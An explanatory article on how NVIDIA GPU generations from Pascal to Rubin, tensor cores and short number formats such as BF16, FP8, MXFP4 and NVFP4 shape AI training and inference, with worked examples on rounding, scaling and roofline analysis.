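# How GPU generations and AI software shape each other: tensor cores, number formats and the pace of AI compute

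## How a GPU multiplies matrices and stores numbers

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that does thousands of simple calculations at once. Engineers first designed GPUs to draw images, and researchers later found that neural networks need the same kind of arithmetic in far larger amounts. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained the image classifier AlexNet in five to six days on two graphics cards that sold for $499 each at launch, according to *The Hot Chip is a Rack* (2025), a tutorial at the annual chip design conference Hot Chips.

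NVIDIA, which made those cards, has since become the main supplier of chips for artificial intelligence (AI). Its data-centre GPU generations since 2016 are Pascal, Volta, Turing, Ampere, Hopper, Blackwell and now Rubin, all named after scientists or mathematicians. Over these generations the company added circuits that only multiply matrices, number formats that use fewer bits, and units that work independently of the main program. Code written for one generation often runs at only part of the next one's full speed, and some does not run at all.

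### Why language models are mostly matrix multiplication

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. A passage of N tokens with d numbers each forms a matrix of N rows and d columns. Most of the model's layers multiply such a matrix by a matrix of weights, the numbers the model learned in training. A typical layer in the Hot Chips tutorial multiplies its input by one weight matrix, applies a simple function to each number in the result, and multiplies by a second weight matrix.

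Each number in the product of two matrices is a dot product. The hardware multiplies a row of the first matrix by a column of the second, entry by entry, and adds up the results. Multiplying an M × K matrix by a K × N matrix takes MN dot products of length K, or about 2MNK operations. For two 128 × 128 matrices, that is 4.2 million operations on 32,768 input numbers, or 128 operations for each number the chip fetches. Adding the same two matrices takes one operation for every two numbers fetched. Multiplication therefore keeps the arithmetic circuits busy, while addition spends nearly all its time waiting for data. *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (Micikevicius, Stosic and colleagues, 2022) treats matrix multiplications and the closely related convolutions as the arithmetic-heavy steps, and notes that memory speed usually limits the rest, such as normalisation and weight updates.

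Training repeats three steps. The forward pass runs text through the model to produce predictions, the backward pass calculates how each weight contributed to the errors (its gradient), and an optimiser adjusts the weights. Both passes consist largely of matrix multiplications. Running a finished model, called inference, needs only the forward pass. The model can process many tokens of a prompt together. When it generates an answer one token at a time, the input shrinks to a single row for each user, and the chip performs only about two operations per number fetched, so memory matters more than arithmetic.

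Attention is the step that lets tokens exchange information, and it sits at the centre of the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. The model multiplies each token's list of numbers by three weight matrices, which gives a query, a key and a value. Comparing one token's query with another's key yields a score for how relevant the second token is to the first, and the value is the content that the second token then contributes. Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues (2026), in *FlashAttention-4*, an attention program for Blackwell GPUs, write the calculation as follows, with the queries, keys and values stacked in matrices Q, K and V:

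S = QKᵀ / √d

P = softmax(S)

O = PV

The matrix S holds a score for every pair of tokens. Softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1 by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of the exponentials in the row. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. In practice, programs first subtract the largest score in the row, which leaves the weights unchanged and keeps every exponential at or below 1. The output O is a weighted average of the values.

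A model runs many such calculations, called heads, side by side. Because S has N² entries, a text twice as long takes four times the work. Fast programs calculate S in small tiles so that they never have to move the whole matrix to slow memory. Attention takes two matrix multiplications in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. Matrix circuits cannot compute the exponentials.

### The parts of a GPU

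CUDA is NVIDIA's system for programming its GPUs. A kernel is a program that runs on the GPU. NVIDIA's *Programming Model* describes a GPU as a collection of streaming multiprocessors (SMs), small processors that each have their own fast memory and calculating units. The B200, a Blackwell chip, has 148 SMs.

A kernel starts many threads, often millions, which all run the same code on different data. CUDA groups the threads into blocks, and all threads in a block run on one SM. Each block is divided into warps of 32 threads, and the threads in a warp execute the same instruction at once. If half the threads in a warp take one branch and half take the other, the hardware runs the branches in turn, with half the warp idle each time. Programmers therefore try to keep the threads in a warp on the same path.

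Memory on a GPU gets faster as it gets smaller and closer to the calculating units. The model's weights sit in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips next to the processor that hold tens or hundreds of gigabytes. All SMs use an L2 cache on the chip itself, which automatically keeps copies of data they have recently used. Each SM also has shared memory, a small, fast store that the kernel's programmer manages by hand. Registers are the fastest store and hold the numbers a thread is currently working on. A thread can have at most 256 registers. According to NVIDIA's *Writing CUDA SIMT Kernels*, every thread of a kernel can reach global memory, CUDA's term for HBM, while only the threads in one block can use the same shared memory, and each register belongs to a single thread.

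Each SM on the B200 reads 128 bytes from shared memory per clock cycle. At 1.85 billion cycles per second, its 148 SMs together read about 35 terabytes per second. The HBM of the H100, the main Hopper chip, delivers 3.3 terabytes per second, according to *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), a study of chip specifications by the research organisation Epoch AI.

Tensor cores and exponential units are the calculating units that matter most for attention. A tensor core, which NVIDIA introduced with Volta, multiplies a small block of one matrix by a small block of another and adds the result to a running total in one instruction. On the B200, the tensor cores of one SM perform 8,192 operations per cycle on 16-bit numbers. The exponential unit, part of what NVIDIA calls the multifunction unit, computes functions such as the exponentials in softmax, at 16 per cycle. Ordinary floating-point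 and integer units do the remaining work.

To multiply two large matrices, a kernel copies a tile of each from HBM into shared memory. Tensor core instructions read the tiles, multiply them and add the products to a running total. Hopper keeps this total in registers, while Blackwell keeps it in tensor memory, a separate 256-kilobyte store in each SM. Once the total is complete, ordinary threads apply any further operations, such as softmax, and the kernel writes the result back to HBM.

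### Asynchronous work

These steps use different hardware, so they can overlap. In an asynchronous operation, the program starts work on a separate unit and carries on with something else, then checks that the work has finished before using the result.

Suppose, with invented round numbers, that copying a tile into shared memory takes 600 cycles, that multiplying it takes 1,000, and that shared memory has room for two tiles. A kernel that copies, multiplies, copies and multiplies in strict order needs 4,800 cycles for three tiles. With asynchronous copies the timeline looks like this:

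| Cycles | Copy unit | Tensor cores |
|---|---|---|
| 0–600 | copies tile 1 | idle |
| 600–1,600 | copies tile 2, done at 1,200 | multiply tile 1 |
| 1,600–2,600 | copies tile 3 into the space of tile 1, done at 2,200 | multiply tile 2 |
| 2,600–3,600 | idle | multiply tile 3 |

The work now takes 3,600 cycles. Only the first copy still adds to the time, and as the run gets longer the kernel approaches 1.6 times its original speed, though no unit has become faster.

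The same technique works with the tensor cores and the exponential unit. Dao's 2025 Hot Chips talk, *DSL for GPU Kernels & Automatic Kernel Authoring with LLMs*, shows the timeline for attention on the B200. Each multiplication of two 128 × 128 tiles takes 512 cycles, and the softmax for one tile takes 1,024. The kernel therefore alternates between two tiles. While the exponential unit computes the softmax of one, the tensor cores complete two multiplications for the other. Programmers arrange this by having one group of warps issue the multiplications while others compute softmax.

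### Sign, exponent and mantissa

How many operations a tensor core completes per cycle depends on how many bits each number has. A number format fixes the meaning of those bits. The simplest format here, INT8, stores whole numbers from −128 to 127. Floating-point formats work like scientific notation in base two, with one bit for the sign, some bits for the exponent and the rest for the mantissa, the digits after the point. NVIDIA's *Floating-Point Computation* gives the value as:

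value = (−1)^sign × 1.mantissa × 2^(exponent − bias)

The bias is a constant that allows the exponent field to represent negative powers. For example, −192 equals −1.5 × 2⁷. In the 32-bit format FP32, whose bias is 127, the sign bit is 1, the exponent field holds 7 + 127 = 134, and the mantissa holds the fraction 0.5. The leading 1 is not stored because ordinary values always have it. When the exponent bits are all zero, the leading digit is 0 instead, which lets the format represent zero and some very small numbers.

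More exponent bits widen the range of numbers a format can hold, and more mantissa bits place those numbers closer together. The table shows each format's largest value as a measure of range. For precision, it shows the gap between 1 and the next larger number, and π (3.14159265…) rounded to the format. The FP6 and FP4 layouts follow the *OCP Microscaling Formats (MX) Specification* (Rouhani, Garegrat and colleagues, 2023), an industry standard written for a group of companies that includes AMD, Intel, Microsoft and NVIDIA. In its notation, E4M3 means four exponent bits and three mantissa bits.

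| Format | Sign + exponent + mantissa bits | Largest value | Gap above 1 | π becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 1 + 8 + 23 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.00000012 | 3.1415927 |
| TF32 | 1 + 8 + 10 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.001 | 3.140625 |
| FP16 | 1 + 5 + 10 | 65,504 | 0.001 | 3.140625 |
| BF16 | 1 + 8 + 7 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.008 | 3.140625 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 1 + 5 + 2 | 57,344 | 0.25 | 3.0 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 1 + 4 + 3 | 448 | 0.125 | 3.25 |
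| INT8 | 8-bit whole number | 127 | 1 | 3 |
| FP6 (E3M2) | 1 + 3 + 2 | 28 | 0.25 | 3.0 |
| FP6 (E2M3) | 1 + 2 + 3 | 7.5 | 0.125 | 3.25 |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 1 + 2 + 1 | 6 | 0.5 | 3 |

FP16 and BF16 are equally long and make opposite choices. FP16 spends its bits on precision and overflows above 65,504. BF16, which Google developed for its own AI chips, keeps the full range of FP32 and gives up three mantissa bits to do so. (That π comes out the same in both is luck.)

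TF32 is a tensor core mode that NVIDIA added in Ampere, and programs don't store numbers in it. The hardware reads FP32 numbers from memory, rounds them to TF32 just before multiplying, and adds up the products in FP32. This is an example of mixed precision, which means doing most of the multiplication in a shorter format while keeping running totals and sensitive steps in a longer one. Kernels for 16-bit and 8-bit numbers also rely on mixed precision.

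Eight bits leave little room, so Micikevicius and colleagues at NVIDIA, Arm and Intel proposed two layouts. They recommend E4M3 for weights and activations, the numbers that flow between layers in the forward pass. They recommend E5M2 for gradients, whose sizes vary more widely. They also raised E4M3's largest value from 240 to 448 by removing its codes for infinity and nearly all its codes for invalid results.

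Even so, a tensor (a matrix or a larger block of numbers) rarely fits the range of a short format. Software therefore multiplies the tensor by a scale factor that brings its largest entry close to the format's largest value, converts it, and undoes the scaling after the matrix multiplication. Converting numbers to a shorter format is called quantisation, and the rounding error it causes grows quickly as the number of bits falls.

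FP4 has only eight magnitudes (0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6), so a single scale for a whole tensor is too coarse. The industry standard gives every block of 32 values its own 8-bit scale, which must be a power of two. NVIDIA's NVFP4, new with Blackwell, uses blocks of 16 and stores each scale in FP8, which allows values between powers of two. For example, if the largest number in a block is 1.5, a scale of 0.25 turns it into 6. In the same block, 0.6 becomes 2.4, which rounds to 2 and converts back to 0.5. The block scales add half a bit per value, for a total of 4.5 bits according to NVIDIA's *Introducing NVFP4 for Efficient and Accurate Low-Precision Inference*. That total excludes one FP32 scale for the whole tensor.

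### The software between a model and the chip

Few people who build models write kernels. Most describe the model in PyTorch, a Python library, as a sequence of operations such as matrix multiplication. PyTorch runs each operation with a prewritten kernel. Many of these kernels come from two NVIDIA libraries, cuBLAS for matrix multiplication and cuDNN for neural-network operations such as convolution and attention.

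Programmers who need a kernel that the libraries lack can write one in CUDA, where they control individual threads. They can also start from CUTLASS, NVIDIA's collection of C++ building blocks for matrix kernels, which has a Python version, CuTe-DSL. Triton, a language from OpenAI, works at a higher level. The programmer describes what a block of threads should do to a tile of data, and a compiler decides what each thread does. Serving engines such as vLLM and NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM work at a higher level still, loading a trained model and running it for many users at once.

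A new chip disturbs these layers very unevenly.

| Layer | When the chip changes |
|---|---|
| A model written in PyTorch | usually stays as it is |
| PyTorch itself, vLLM, TensorRT-LLM | need a release that selects the new kernels and formats |
| cuBLAS, cuDNN | NVIDIA supplies new kernels behind the same function calls |
| Triton | the compiler changes, and most kernels can stay |
| CUTLASS, CuTe-DSL, thread-level CUDA | programmers rewrite the parts that use tensor cores |

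TF32 arrived smoothly with Ampere because the change was confined to the middle of this stack. NVIDIA made TF32 the default for convolutions in cuDNN 8.0, and PyTorch 1.7 turned it on for Ampere chips, so people training in FP32 got the faster arithmetic without changing their models. NVIDIA kept FP32 as the default in cuBLAS because scientists also use that library and need the extra digits, so the AI frameworks had to enable TF32 there.

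Blackwell made more work for kernel writers. Zadouri and colleagues point out that it cannot run Hopper's tensor core instructions, so a Hopper attention kernel will not work on it unchanged. NVIDIA now also offers a tile-based way to write CUDA kernels and promises that the same source will run on different architectures, but it still considers thread-level code necessary for some algorithms.

Number formats also depend on the software that runs the model. NVIDIA's announcement of NVFP4 listed TensorRT-LLM and vLLM as engines that could already run the format, with SGLang still to come. According to *NVFP4*, a glossary entry by the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, the format speeds up a model only if the engine supports that model's operations.

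Tools that are easier to learn generally produce slower kernels. Dao estimates that, on kernels limited by arithmetic, PyTorch's own compiler reaches 70–80% of the best achievable speed and takes hours to days to learn. Triton reaches 80–90% and takes days to weeks, while CuTe-DSL reaches 100% and takes weeks to months. These are a specialist's rules of thumb, and they can be far off for a demanding kernel on a new chip. In tests by Zadouri and colleagues, their CuTe-DSL attention kernel ran up to 2.7 times as fast as a Triton version on the B200.

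### Peak rate, utilisation and roofline analysis

Manufacturers advertise a chip's peak rate, the most operations per second it can perform in a given number format. This rate can be calculated from the chip's design. Each of the B200's 148 SMs performs 8,192 operations per cycle in BF16, and the chip runs at 1.85 billion cycles per second, so its peak rate is 8,192 × 148 × 1.85 billion, or about 2.24 quadrillion operations per second. NVIDIA's specification lists 2.25 quadrillion.

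Utilisation is the rate a program achieves divided by the peak rate. The fastest attention kernel that Zadouri and colleagues report reaches 1,613 trillion operations per second on the B200, a utilisation of 71%. Whole training runs have lower utilisation because they include steps that tensor cores cannot speed up and because chips have to exchange data. Epoch AI gives a range of 20% to 70% for machine-learning training, depending on the model's size and how its builders spread it across chips.

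A GPU utilisation figure means little unless the number format is given. The H100 peaks at about 990 trillion operations per second in FP16 and about 1,980 trillion in INT8. A program that runs at 400 trillion operations per second therefore reaches about 40% of the FP16 peak but only about 20% of the INT8 peak.

Roofline analysis helps to explain why a kernel falls short of the peak. The analyst counts the cycles that each hardware unit needs for a task and looks for the largest count. If all units overlap perfectly, the task takes that long and no less. Zadouri and colleagues do this for one tile of attention on the B200, with 128 queries, 128 keys and 128 numbers in each query:

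- The two matrix multiplications take 4 × 128 × 128 × 128 operations, about 8.4 million. At 8,192 per cycle the tensor cores need 1,024 cycles.
- Softmax takes one exponential for each of the 128 × 128 scores. At 16 per cycle the exponential unit needs 1,024 cycles.
- The tensor cores read the tiles of Q, K and V from shared memory, 98,304 bytes in BF16. At 128 bytes per cycle that takes 768 cycles.

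The three jobs would take 2,816 cycles if they ran one after another, and the tensor cores would be busy for only 36% of that time. With perfect overlap, the tile takes 1,024 cycles. Real kernels fall between these two figures, partly because the count leaves out ordinary arithmetic and data movement through registers and the L2 cache.

Whether the tensor cores and the exponential unit take equally long depends on the query size and the chip. With 64 numbers per query, the multiplications would need half as many cycles and the exponentials just as many as before. Hopper's exponential unit is as fast as the B200's, but its tensor cores perform 4,096 operations per cycle and would need 2,048 cycles for the same tile, so the multiplications are the bottleneck on Hopper. Doubling the B200's tensor core speed again would cut the multiplications to 512 cycles, but the tile would still take 1,024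 because of the exponentials.

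## Arithmetic theory: why fewer bits are faster and what they lose

The speed of a tensor core depends on how many multipliers fit into its share of the chip and on how fast numbers can reach them. Shorter formats help with both, but they shrink the multipliers much more than the wiring.

### What a multiplication costs

A chip multiplies two floating-point numbers much as people multiply on paper. It multiplies every bit of one mantissa by every bit of the other and adds up the rows, but it only has to add the exponents. An n-bit multiplier therefore needs roughly n² adders and simple logic gates, according to *Pareto-Optimal Quantized ResNet Is Mostly 4-bit* (2021), a study of image classifiers in short number formats. The implicit leading 1 counts as a bit, so FP8 in the E4M3 layout needs a 4 × 4 array even though it stores only three mantissa bits.

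| Format | Mantissa bits, with the leading 1 | Squared | Share of FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 24 | 576 | 100% |
| FP16 | 11 | 121 | 21% |
| BF16 | 8 | 64 | 11% |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 4 | 16 | 2.8% |
| FP4 | 2 | 4 | 0.7% |

Real circuits follow the rule fairly well. *BFloat16* (Wang and Kanwar, 2019), Google's account of the format, reports that a BF16 multiplier is about half the size of an FP16 one and an eighth the size of an FP32 one. The rule predicts 53% and a ninth. In *Fractional Power-of-Two Quantization for Efficient and Effective Multiplier-Free LLM Inference* (2026), an integer multiplier needed 5.2 times as many gates for 8-bit inputs as for 4-bit inputs, somewhat more than the predicted four.

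Bill Dally, NVIDIA's chief scientist, compares the energy and area of common operations in *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023). The energy figures come from a 2014 talk by Mark Horowitz and the areas from circuits for a 45-nanometre process. Today's chips need much less of both, but the ratios are still useful. A picojoule (pJ) is a trillionth of a joule.

| Operation | Energy (pJ) | Area (µm²) |
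|---|---|---|
| 8-bit integer addition | 0.03 | 36 |
| 32-bit integer addition | 0.1 | 137 |
| 8-bit integer multiplication | 0.2 | 282 |
| 32-bit integer multiplication | 3.1 | 3,495 |
| FP16 addition | 0.4 | 1,360 |
| FP32 addition | 0.9 | 4,184 |
| FP16 multiplication | 1.1 | 1,640 |
| FP32 multiplication | 3.7 | 7,700 |
| Reading 32 bits from a small on-chip memory | 5 | n/a |
| Reading 32 bits from DRAM, the chip's main memory | 640 | n/a |

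Going from 8 to 32 bits makes an integer multiplier 12 times as large but an integer adder only about four times as large. An FP32 multiplier is 4.7 times the size of an FP16 one, almost exactly the ratio of the squares of their significand widths (24 and 11 bits).

### Why half the bits usually give twice the speed

Multipliers alone would let a chip run FP8 four times as fast as BF16, but the chip must also move and store the numbers, which takes resources in proportion to their length. Dally, in *Energy Efficiency and AI Hardware* (2023), estimates that moving one bit one millimetre across a chip takes about 100 femtojoules (thousandths of a picojoule), while adding takes about one femtojoule per bit. The energy used in an addition would therefore move its inputs only about a hundredth of a millimetre.

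A circuit with wires for one 16-bit number per input can take in two 8-bit numbers instead and complete two multiplications per cycle. Four FP8 multipliers would fit in the area of its BF16 multiplier, but feeding all four would take twice as many wires. *TransDot* (2026) describes a unit that handles several formats and completes 2, 4, 8 and 16 billion operations per second in FP32, FP16, FP8 and FP4. The energy per operation falls from 3.75 pJ in FP32 to 1.85, 0.84 and 0.41 pJ in the shorter formats. The multiplier takes up only about a third of the unit, and the rest shifts, adds, rounds and handles exponents. In *MFSA* (2026), a different multi-format design, energy per operation also fell about eightfold for numbers an eighth as long, from 3.68 pJ in FP32 to 0.45 pJ in FP4.

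The adders that keep the running total in FP32 don't shrink with the inputs. By the gate counts in *FP8 versus INT8 for efficient deep learning inference* (2023), E4M3 arithmetic with an FP32 total needs 183% more gates than INT8. Tensor cores can reduce this overhead because they add up many products at a time. In the hardware model of *INT v.s. FP* (2025), all the multipliers in a group share one circuit for normalising the sum, so its overhead per multiplication falls as the group grows.

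Doubling the speed when the bits are halved is a design choice, and NVIDIA has departed from that pattern in both directions. Its paper *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) lists Blackwell's FP8 at twice the BF16 rate. It lists FP4 at four times the BF16 rate on the GB200 but six times on the GB300, which uses the later B300 chip. FP6 runs no faster than FP8 on either one.

Shorter formats save far less energy outside tensor cores. Dally puts the overhead of a GPU instruction, such as fetching and decoding, at 30 pJ and the arithmetic of one FP16 multiply-add at 1.5 pJ, so halving the arithmetic energy would hardly change the total. A tensor core instruction on 16-bit numbers uses 110 pJ for arithmetic with the same 30 pJ of overhead.

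Reading a number from memory takes far more energy than doing arithmetic on it, whatever the format. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) gives about 0.15 pJ for an FP16 operation and about 5 pJ for each bit read from DRAM, so fetching one FP16 number takes as much energy as some 530 operations. By these figures, a chip that read two 128 × 128 tiles from DRAM and multiplied them, doing 128 operations per number read, would spend about four times as much energy on reading as on arithmetic. The gap has also been widening. Jouppi (2024), in *ML*, a talk on Google's AI chips, noted that the energy needed for arithmetic had fallen about threefold since 2014, while the energy needed for on-chip memory had stayed about the same. Halving the number of bits halves the energy for reading, which helps even when the tensor cores are idle.

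### Range and rounding

A shorter format loses range, precision or both. Dynamic range is the ratio between the largest number a format can hold and the smallest above zero. FP16 covers about 40 doublings, E4M3 about 18, and FP4 only 3.6, from 0.5 to 6. A number too large for the format becomes either the format's largest value (saturation) or infinity (overflow). A number far enough below the smallest value becomes zero (underflow), which in FP4 happens to every number smaller than 0.25.

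Within a format's range, the error comes from rounding to the nearest available value. For a mantissa of t bits, counting the leading 1, the relative error is at most 2⁻ᵗ. Nicholas Higham's *What Is Bfloat16 Arithmetic?* calls this bound the unit roundoff. It is about 0.05% for FP16, 0.4% for BF16, 6% for E4M3 and 25% for FP4.

Range is often the more pressing problem in training. Gradients can be tiny, and FP16 cannot represent any value between zero and about 0.00000006. Programs that train in FP16 therefore usually multiply the loss (the measure of the model's error) by a large constant to enlarge the gradients, then divide the gradients by the same constant later. Wang and Kanwar report that BF16 does not need this step.

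### Why totals stay in FP32

Short formats handle long sums badly, and a dot product in a language model often has thousands of terms. If you add 1 repeatedly in BF16, the total stops growing at 256. The next BF16 value is 258, so 257 falls halfway and the usual rule for ties rounds it back to 256. The same sum stops at 2,048 in FP16 and at 16.8 million in FP32.

When the total is kept in a longer format, little accuracy is lost elsewhere, because the product of two 8-bit mantissas has at most 16 bits and fits into FP32 without rounding. According to Jouppi, Google's software already stored FP32 numbers in 16 bits by cutting off the end. He says the company's engineers realised that a chip with BF16 inputs, exact products and FP32 totals would give identical results to that software with less multiplier hardware.

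Weights have the same problem over a training run. A BF16 weight of 1.0 cannot change by 0.001 because the next value up is 1.008, so a thousand such updates would leave it at 1.0. Rouhani, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Microscaling Data Formats for Deep Learning*, keep a master copy of the weights in FP32, update it at every step, and convert it to the short format for the multiplications.

### Stochastic rounding

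Rounding to the nearest value always gives the same error for the same input. For example, in FP4 with a scale of 1, 1,000 gradient entries of 0.2 each round to 0, so their sum is 0 instead of 200.

Stochastic rounding picks one of the two neighbouring values at random, with the nearer one more likely. Let x lie between neighbours a and b. The chip rounds up to b with probability (x − a)/(b − a) and down to a with probability (b − x)/(b − a). The average result is:

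a(b − x)/(b − a) + b(x − a)/(b − a) = x(b − a)/(b − a) = x

The terms in ab cancel, so the error is zero on average. In the example, each 0.2 becomes 0.5 with probability 0.4 and otherwise 0. The expected sum is 200, and the actual sum is typically within about 8 of that.

Stochastic rounding adds more noise to each number than nearest rounding does. For a value x between representable neighbors a and b, the variance is (x − a)(b − x), and if x is equally likely to be anywhere in the gap, the mean squared error is twice that of nearest rounding. Stochastic rounding is therefore worthwhile where many values are added and their errors can cancel. *Efficient Quantization Training with Stochastic Rounding via Structured Subspace Randomness* (2026) notes that the error bounds grow only with the square root of the problem size if the random draws are independent, and that sharing random thresholds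 between values breaks this assumption. NVIDIA recommends stochastic rounding for gradients and nearest rounding for weights and activations, and Blackwell's instructions for converting to FP4 support both.

The proof holds only for numbers between two available values, so a number beyond the largest value still saturates. According to *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026), hardware that draws too few random bits also brings back some bias.

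### One scale for how many values?

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit*, compare FP4 to a ruler marked at 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, with either sign. The scale sets which stretch of the number line the ruler covers. It is usually the largest magnitude in the group divided by 6, which puts that number at an end of the ruler.

Suppose the largest number in a block is 0.6. The scale is then 0.1, and 0.14 becomes 1.4, which rounds to 1.5 and converts back to 0.15. If one outlier of 6.0 enters the block, the scale rises to 1 and everything else suffers:

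| Original value | Result with a scale of 0.1 | Result with a scale of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 0.14 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

An outlier can reduce the precision of every value that shares its scale, which may be millions of numbers if a whole tensor uses one scale. Giving each smaller group of values its own scale limits the loss but takes more storage.

| Values per scale | Length of each scale | Extra bits per value | Example |
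|---|---|---|---|
| Whole tensor | 32 bits | almost none | simple FP8 and INT8 schemes |
| 128 | 32 bits | 0.25 | activations and gradients in NVIDIA's FP8 training run |
| 32 | 8 bits | 0.25 | MXFP4 |
| 16 | 8 bits | 0.5 | NVFP4 |

Halving NVFP4's blocks again, to eight values, would raise total storage from 4.5 to 5 bits per value. *Training LLMs with MXFP4* (2025) notes that small blocks help only if the numbers in a block are roughly similar in size.

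Software can also choose a smaller scale and clip the outlier to the largest value that scale allows. Dally treats this as a trade between two errors, since a smaller scale reduces rounding error on ordinary values but increases clipping error on the largest ones. In the example above, a scale of 0.1 would preserve 0.14 but turn the outlier of 6.0 into 0.6. NVIDIA usually avoids clipping in training because it was associated with unstable runs in earlier experiments with 8-bit formats.

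### MXFP4 and NVFP4

MXFP4 is the 4-bit format in the industry standard. It stores values in the same FP4 layout as NVFP4 and differs only in its scales. Blackwell multiplies both formats at the same speed.

| | MXFP4 | NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|
| Values per block | 32 | 16 |
| Block scale | 8 bits, powers of two only | 8 bits, FP8 (E4M3) |
| Scale for the whole tensor | none | one FP32 number |
| Bits per value | 4.25 | 4.5 |

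A power-of-two scale rarely maps a block's largest number exactly to 6, the largest value the 4-bit format can hold. In the block with a largest value of 0.6, the ideal scale is 0.1, but the nearest power of two is 0.125. Dividing 0.6 by 0.125 gives 4.8, which rounds to 4 and converts back to 0.5, and 0.14 comes back as 0.125. NVFP4 can use a scale much closer to 0.1.

NVIDIA's worst case is a block whose largest value is just above 3. The ideal scale is slightly over 0.5, and rounding it up to the next power of two gives 1. The largest number then rounds to 3, and the block never uses the values 4 and 6, so it covers 2.6 of the format's 3.6 doublings of range. Rouhani and colleagues' conversion method would give a scale of 0.5 and keep the full range. But it would also give 0.5 for a block whose largest value is 3.9, and that value would saturate and come back as 3.

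NVFP4's finer E4M3 scales can't exceed 448, while MXFP4's scales run from 2⁻¹²⁷ to 2¹²⁷. NVFP4 therefore needs its extra FP32 scale to bring the whole tensor into range. A program has to read the tensor once to find that scale from the largest value, and again to convert the tensor. NVIDIA suggests scaling smaller pieces to avoid the extra pass through memory.

Scales also limit how a matrix can be divided into blocks. The tensor core adds up the products within a block, multiplies the sum by the scales of both inputs and adds the result to a running total. The blocks must therefore run along the rows of the first matrix and down the columns of the second. The backward pass uses the weights transposed, with rows and columns swapped, so its blocks group the weights differently and the same weight can round to different values in the two passes. Training recipes have to deal with this mismatch.

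### Spreading an outlier with a Hadamard rotation

Another way to handle an outlier is to mix it with its neighbours before rounding. The smallest Hadamard transform turns a pair (a, b) into ((a + b)/√2, (a − b)/√2), so (6, 0) becomes (4.24, 4.24). Larger versions come from a recursive rule, given here as in *Rethinking Shrinkage Bias in LLM FP4 Pretraining* (2026):

H₂ₙ = (1/√2) × [Hₙ, Hₙ; Hₙ, −Hₙ], starting from H₁ = 1

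The semicolon separates the upper and lower halves of the matrix. For 16 values, each output adds some of the inputs, subtracts the others and divides the result by four. The transform is a rotation (sometimes with a reflection), so it preserves the sum of the squares.

In a block with one value of 6.0 and fifteen of 0.14, plain FP4 with a scale of 1 keeps the 6.0 and rounds the rest to zero. The Hadamard transform instead gives one value of (6 + 15 × 0.14)/4 = 2.025 and fifteen of (6 − 0.14)/4 = 1.465. The largest number is now about two thirds smaller, so the scale drops to 0.3375. In FP4 the block becomes one 6 and fifteen 4s, which convert back to 2.025 and 1.35. Undoing the transform gives 5.57 for the outlier and 0.17 for each of the others, so the small values are no longer lost, but the large one is less accurate.

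In practice nobody has to undo the rotation separately. If a program rotates both inputs of a matrix multiplication, the rotations cancel inside the product:

(AH)(HᵀB) = A(HHᵀ)B = AB

Rotating only one input would change the answer. The rotation can also create the kind of outlier it is meant to remove. For example, it would turn sixteen numbers near 1.5 into one number near 6 and fifteen small ones. Programs therefore flip the signs at randomly chosen positions before the transform, which makes this unlikely. Like the rotation, the flips cancel in the product.

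My example favours rotation because all the small values are equal. With a block of four values, 6.0, 0.14, 0.6 and −0.3, plain rounding gives 6, 0, 0.5 and −0.5, while rotating, rounding and rotating back gives 6.20, 0.56, 0.56 and −0.56, which is worse overall. Rotation spreads a lone outlier across the block, pushing all the numbers towards the top of the FP4 range, where neighbouring values are furthest apart. *Rethinking Shrinkage Bias in LLM FP4 Pretraining* likewise finds that the net effect on the error depends on the spacing of the FP4 values.

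### How much error a network tolerates

These calculations give the error in a number or a sum, but they can't predict how much error a trained network will tolerate, because the 25% bound for FP4 is the same for a model that works and a model that fails. Google also relied on experience when it chose BF16. Wang and Kanwar say that years of training had shown neural networks to be far more sensitive to the size of the exponent than to the size of the mantissa.

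Experimental results from small models may not hold for large ones. When NVIDIA trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters in NVFP4, Hadamard transforms of 2, 4, 16 and 128 values gave virtually the same loss. In a model ten times as large, switching from 16 values to 4 increased the loss. Random sign flips made no difference in the small model but helped in the large one. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026), a comparison of training recipes on medium-sized language models, leaves open whether its conclusions hold for larger production runs, other kinds of data or other FP4 formats.

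## Manufacturers' specifications: what each generation added, Pascal to Rubin

NVIDIA has to build number formats into its hardware, although only experiments can show how few bits a network tolerates. Most of its GPU generations since 2016 have added shorter formats. The table gives peak dense rates from NVIDIA's white papers and product pages, in trillions of operations per second. Dense rates count only the operations a chip performs, while sparse rates also count multiplications that it skips because a value is zero.

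| Chip | Year | FP32 | TF32 | FP16 or BF16 | FP8 | FP4 | Memory (TB/s) | Power (W) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 (Pascal) | 2016 | 10.6 | – | 21.2 | – | – | 0.73 | 300 |
| V100 (Volta) | 2017 | 15.7 | – | 125 | – | – | 0.9 | 300 |
| A100 (Ampere) | 2020 | 19.5 | 156 | 312 | – | – | 1.6 | 400 |
| H100 (Hopper) | 2022 | 67 | 495 | 990 | 1,980 | – | 3.3 | 700 |
| GB200 (Blackwell) | 2024 | 80 | 1,250 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 8 | 1,200 |
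| GB300 (Blackwell Ultra) | 2025 | 80 | 1,250 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 15,000 | 8 | 1,400 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 130 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 17,500 | 35,000 | 19.2 | not listed |

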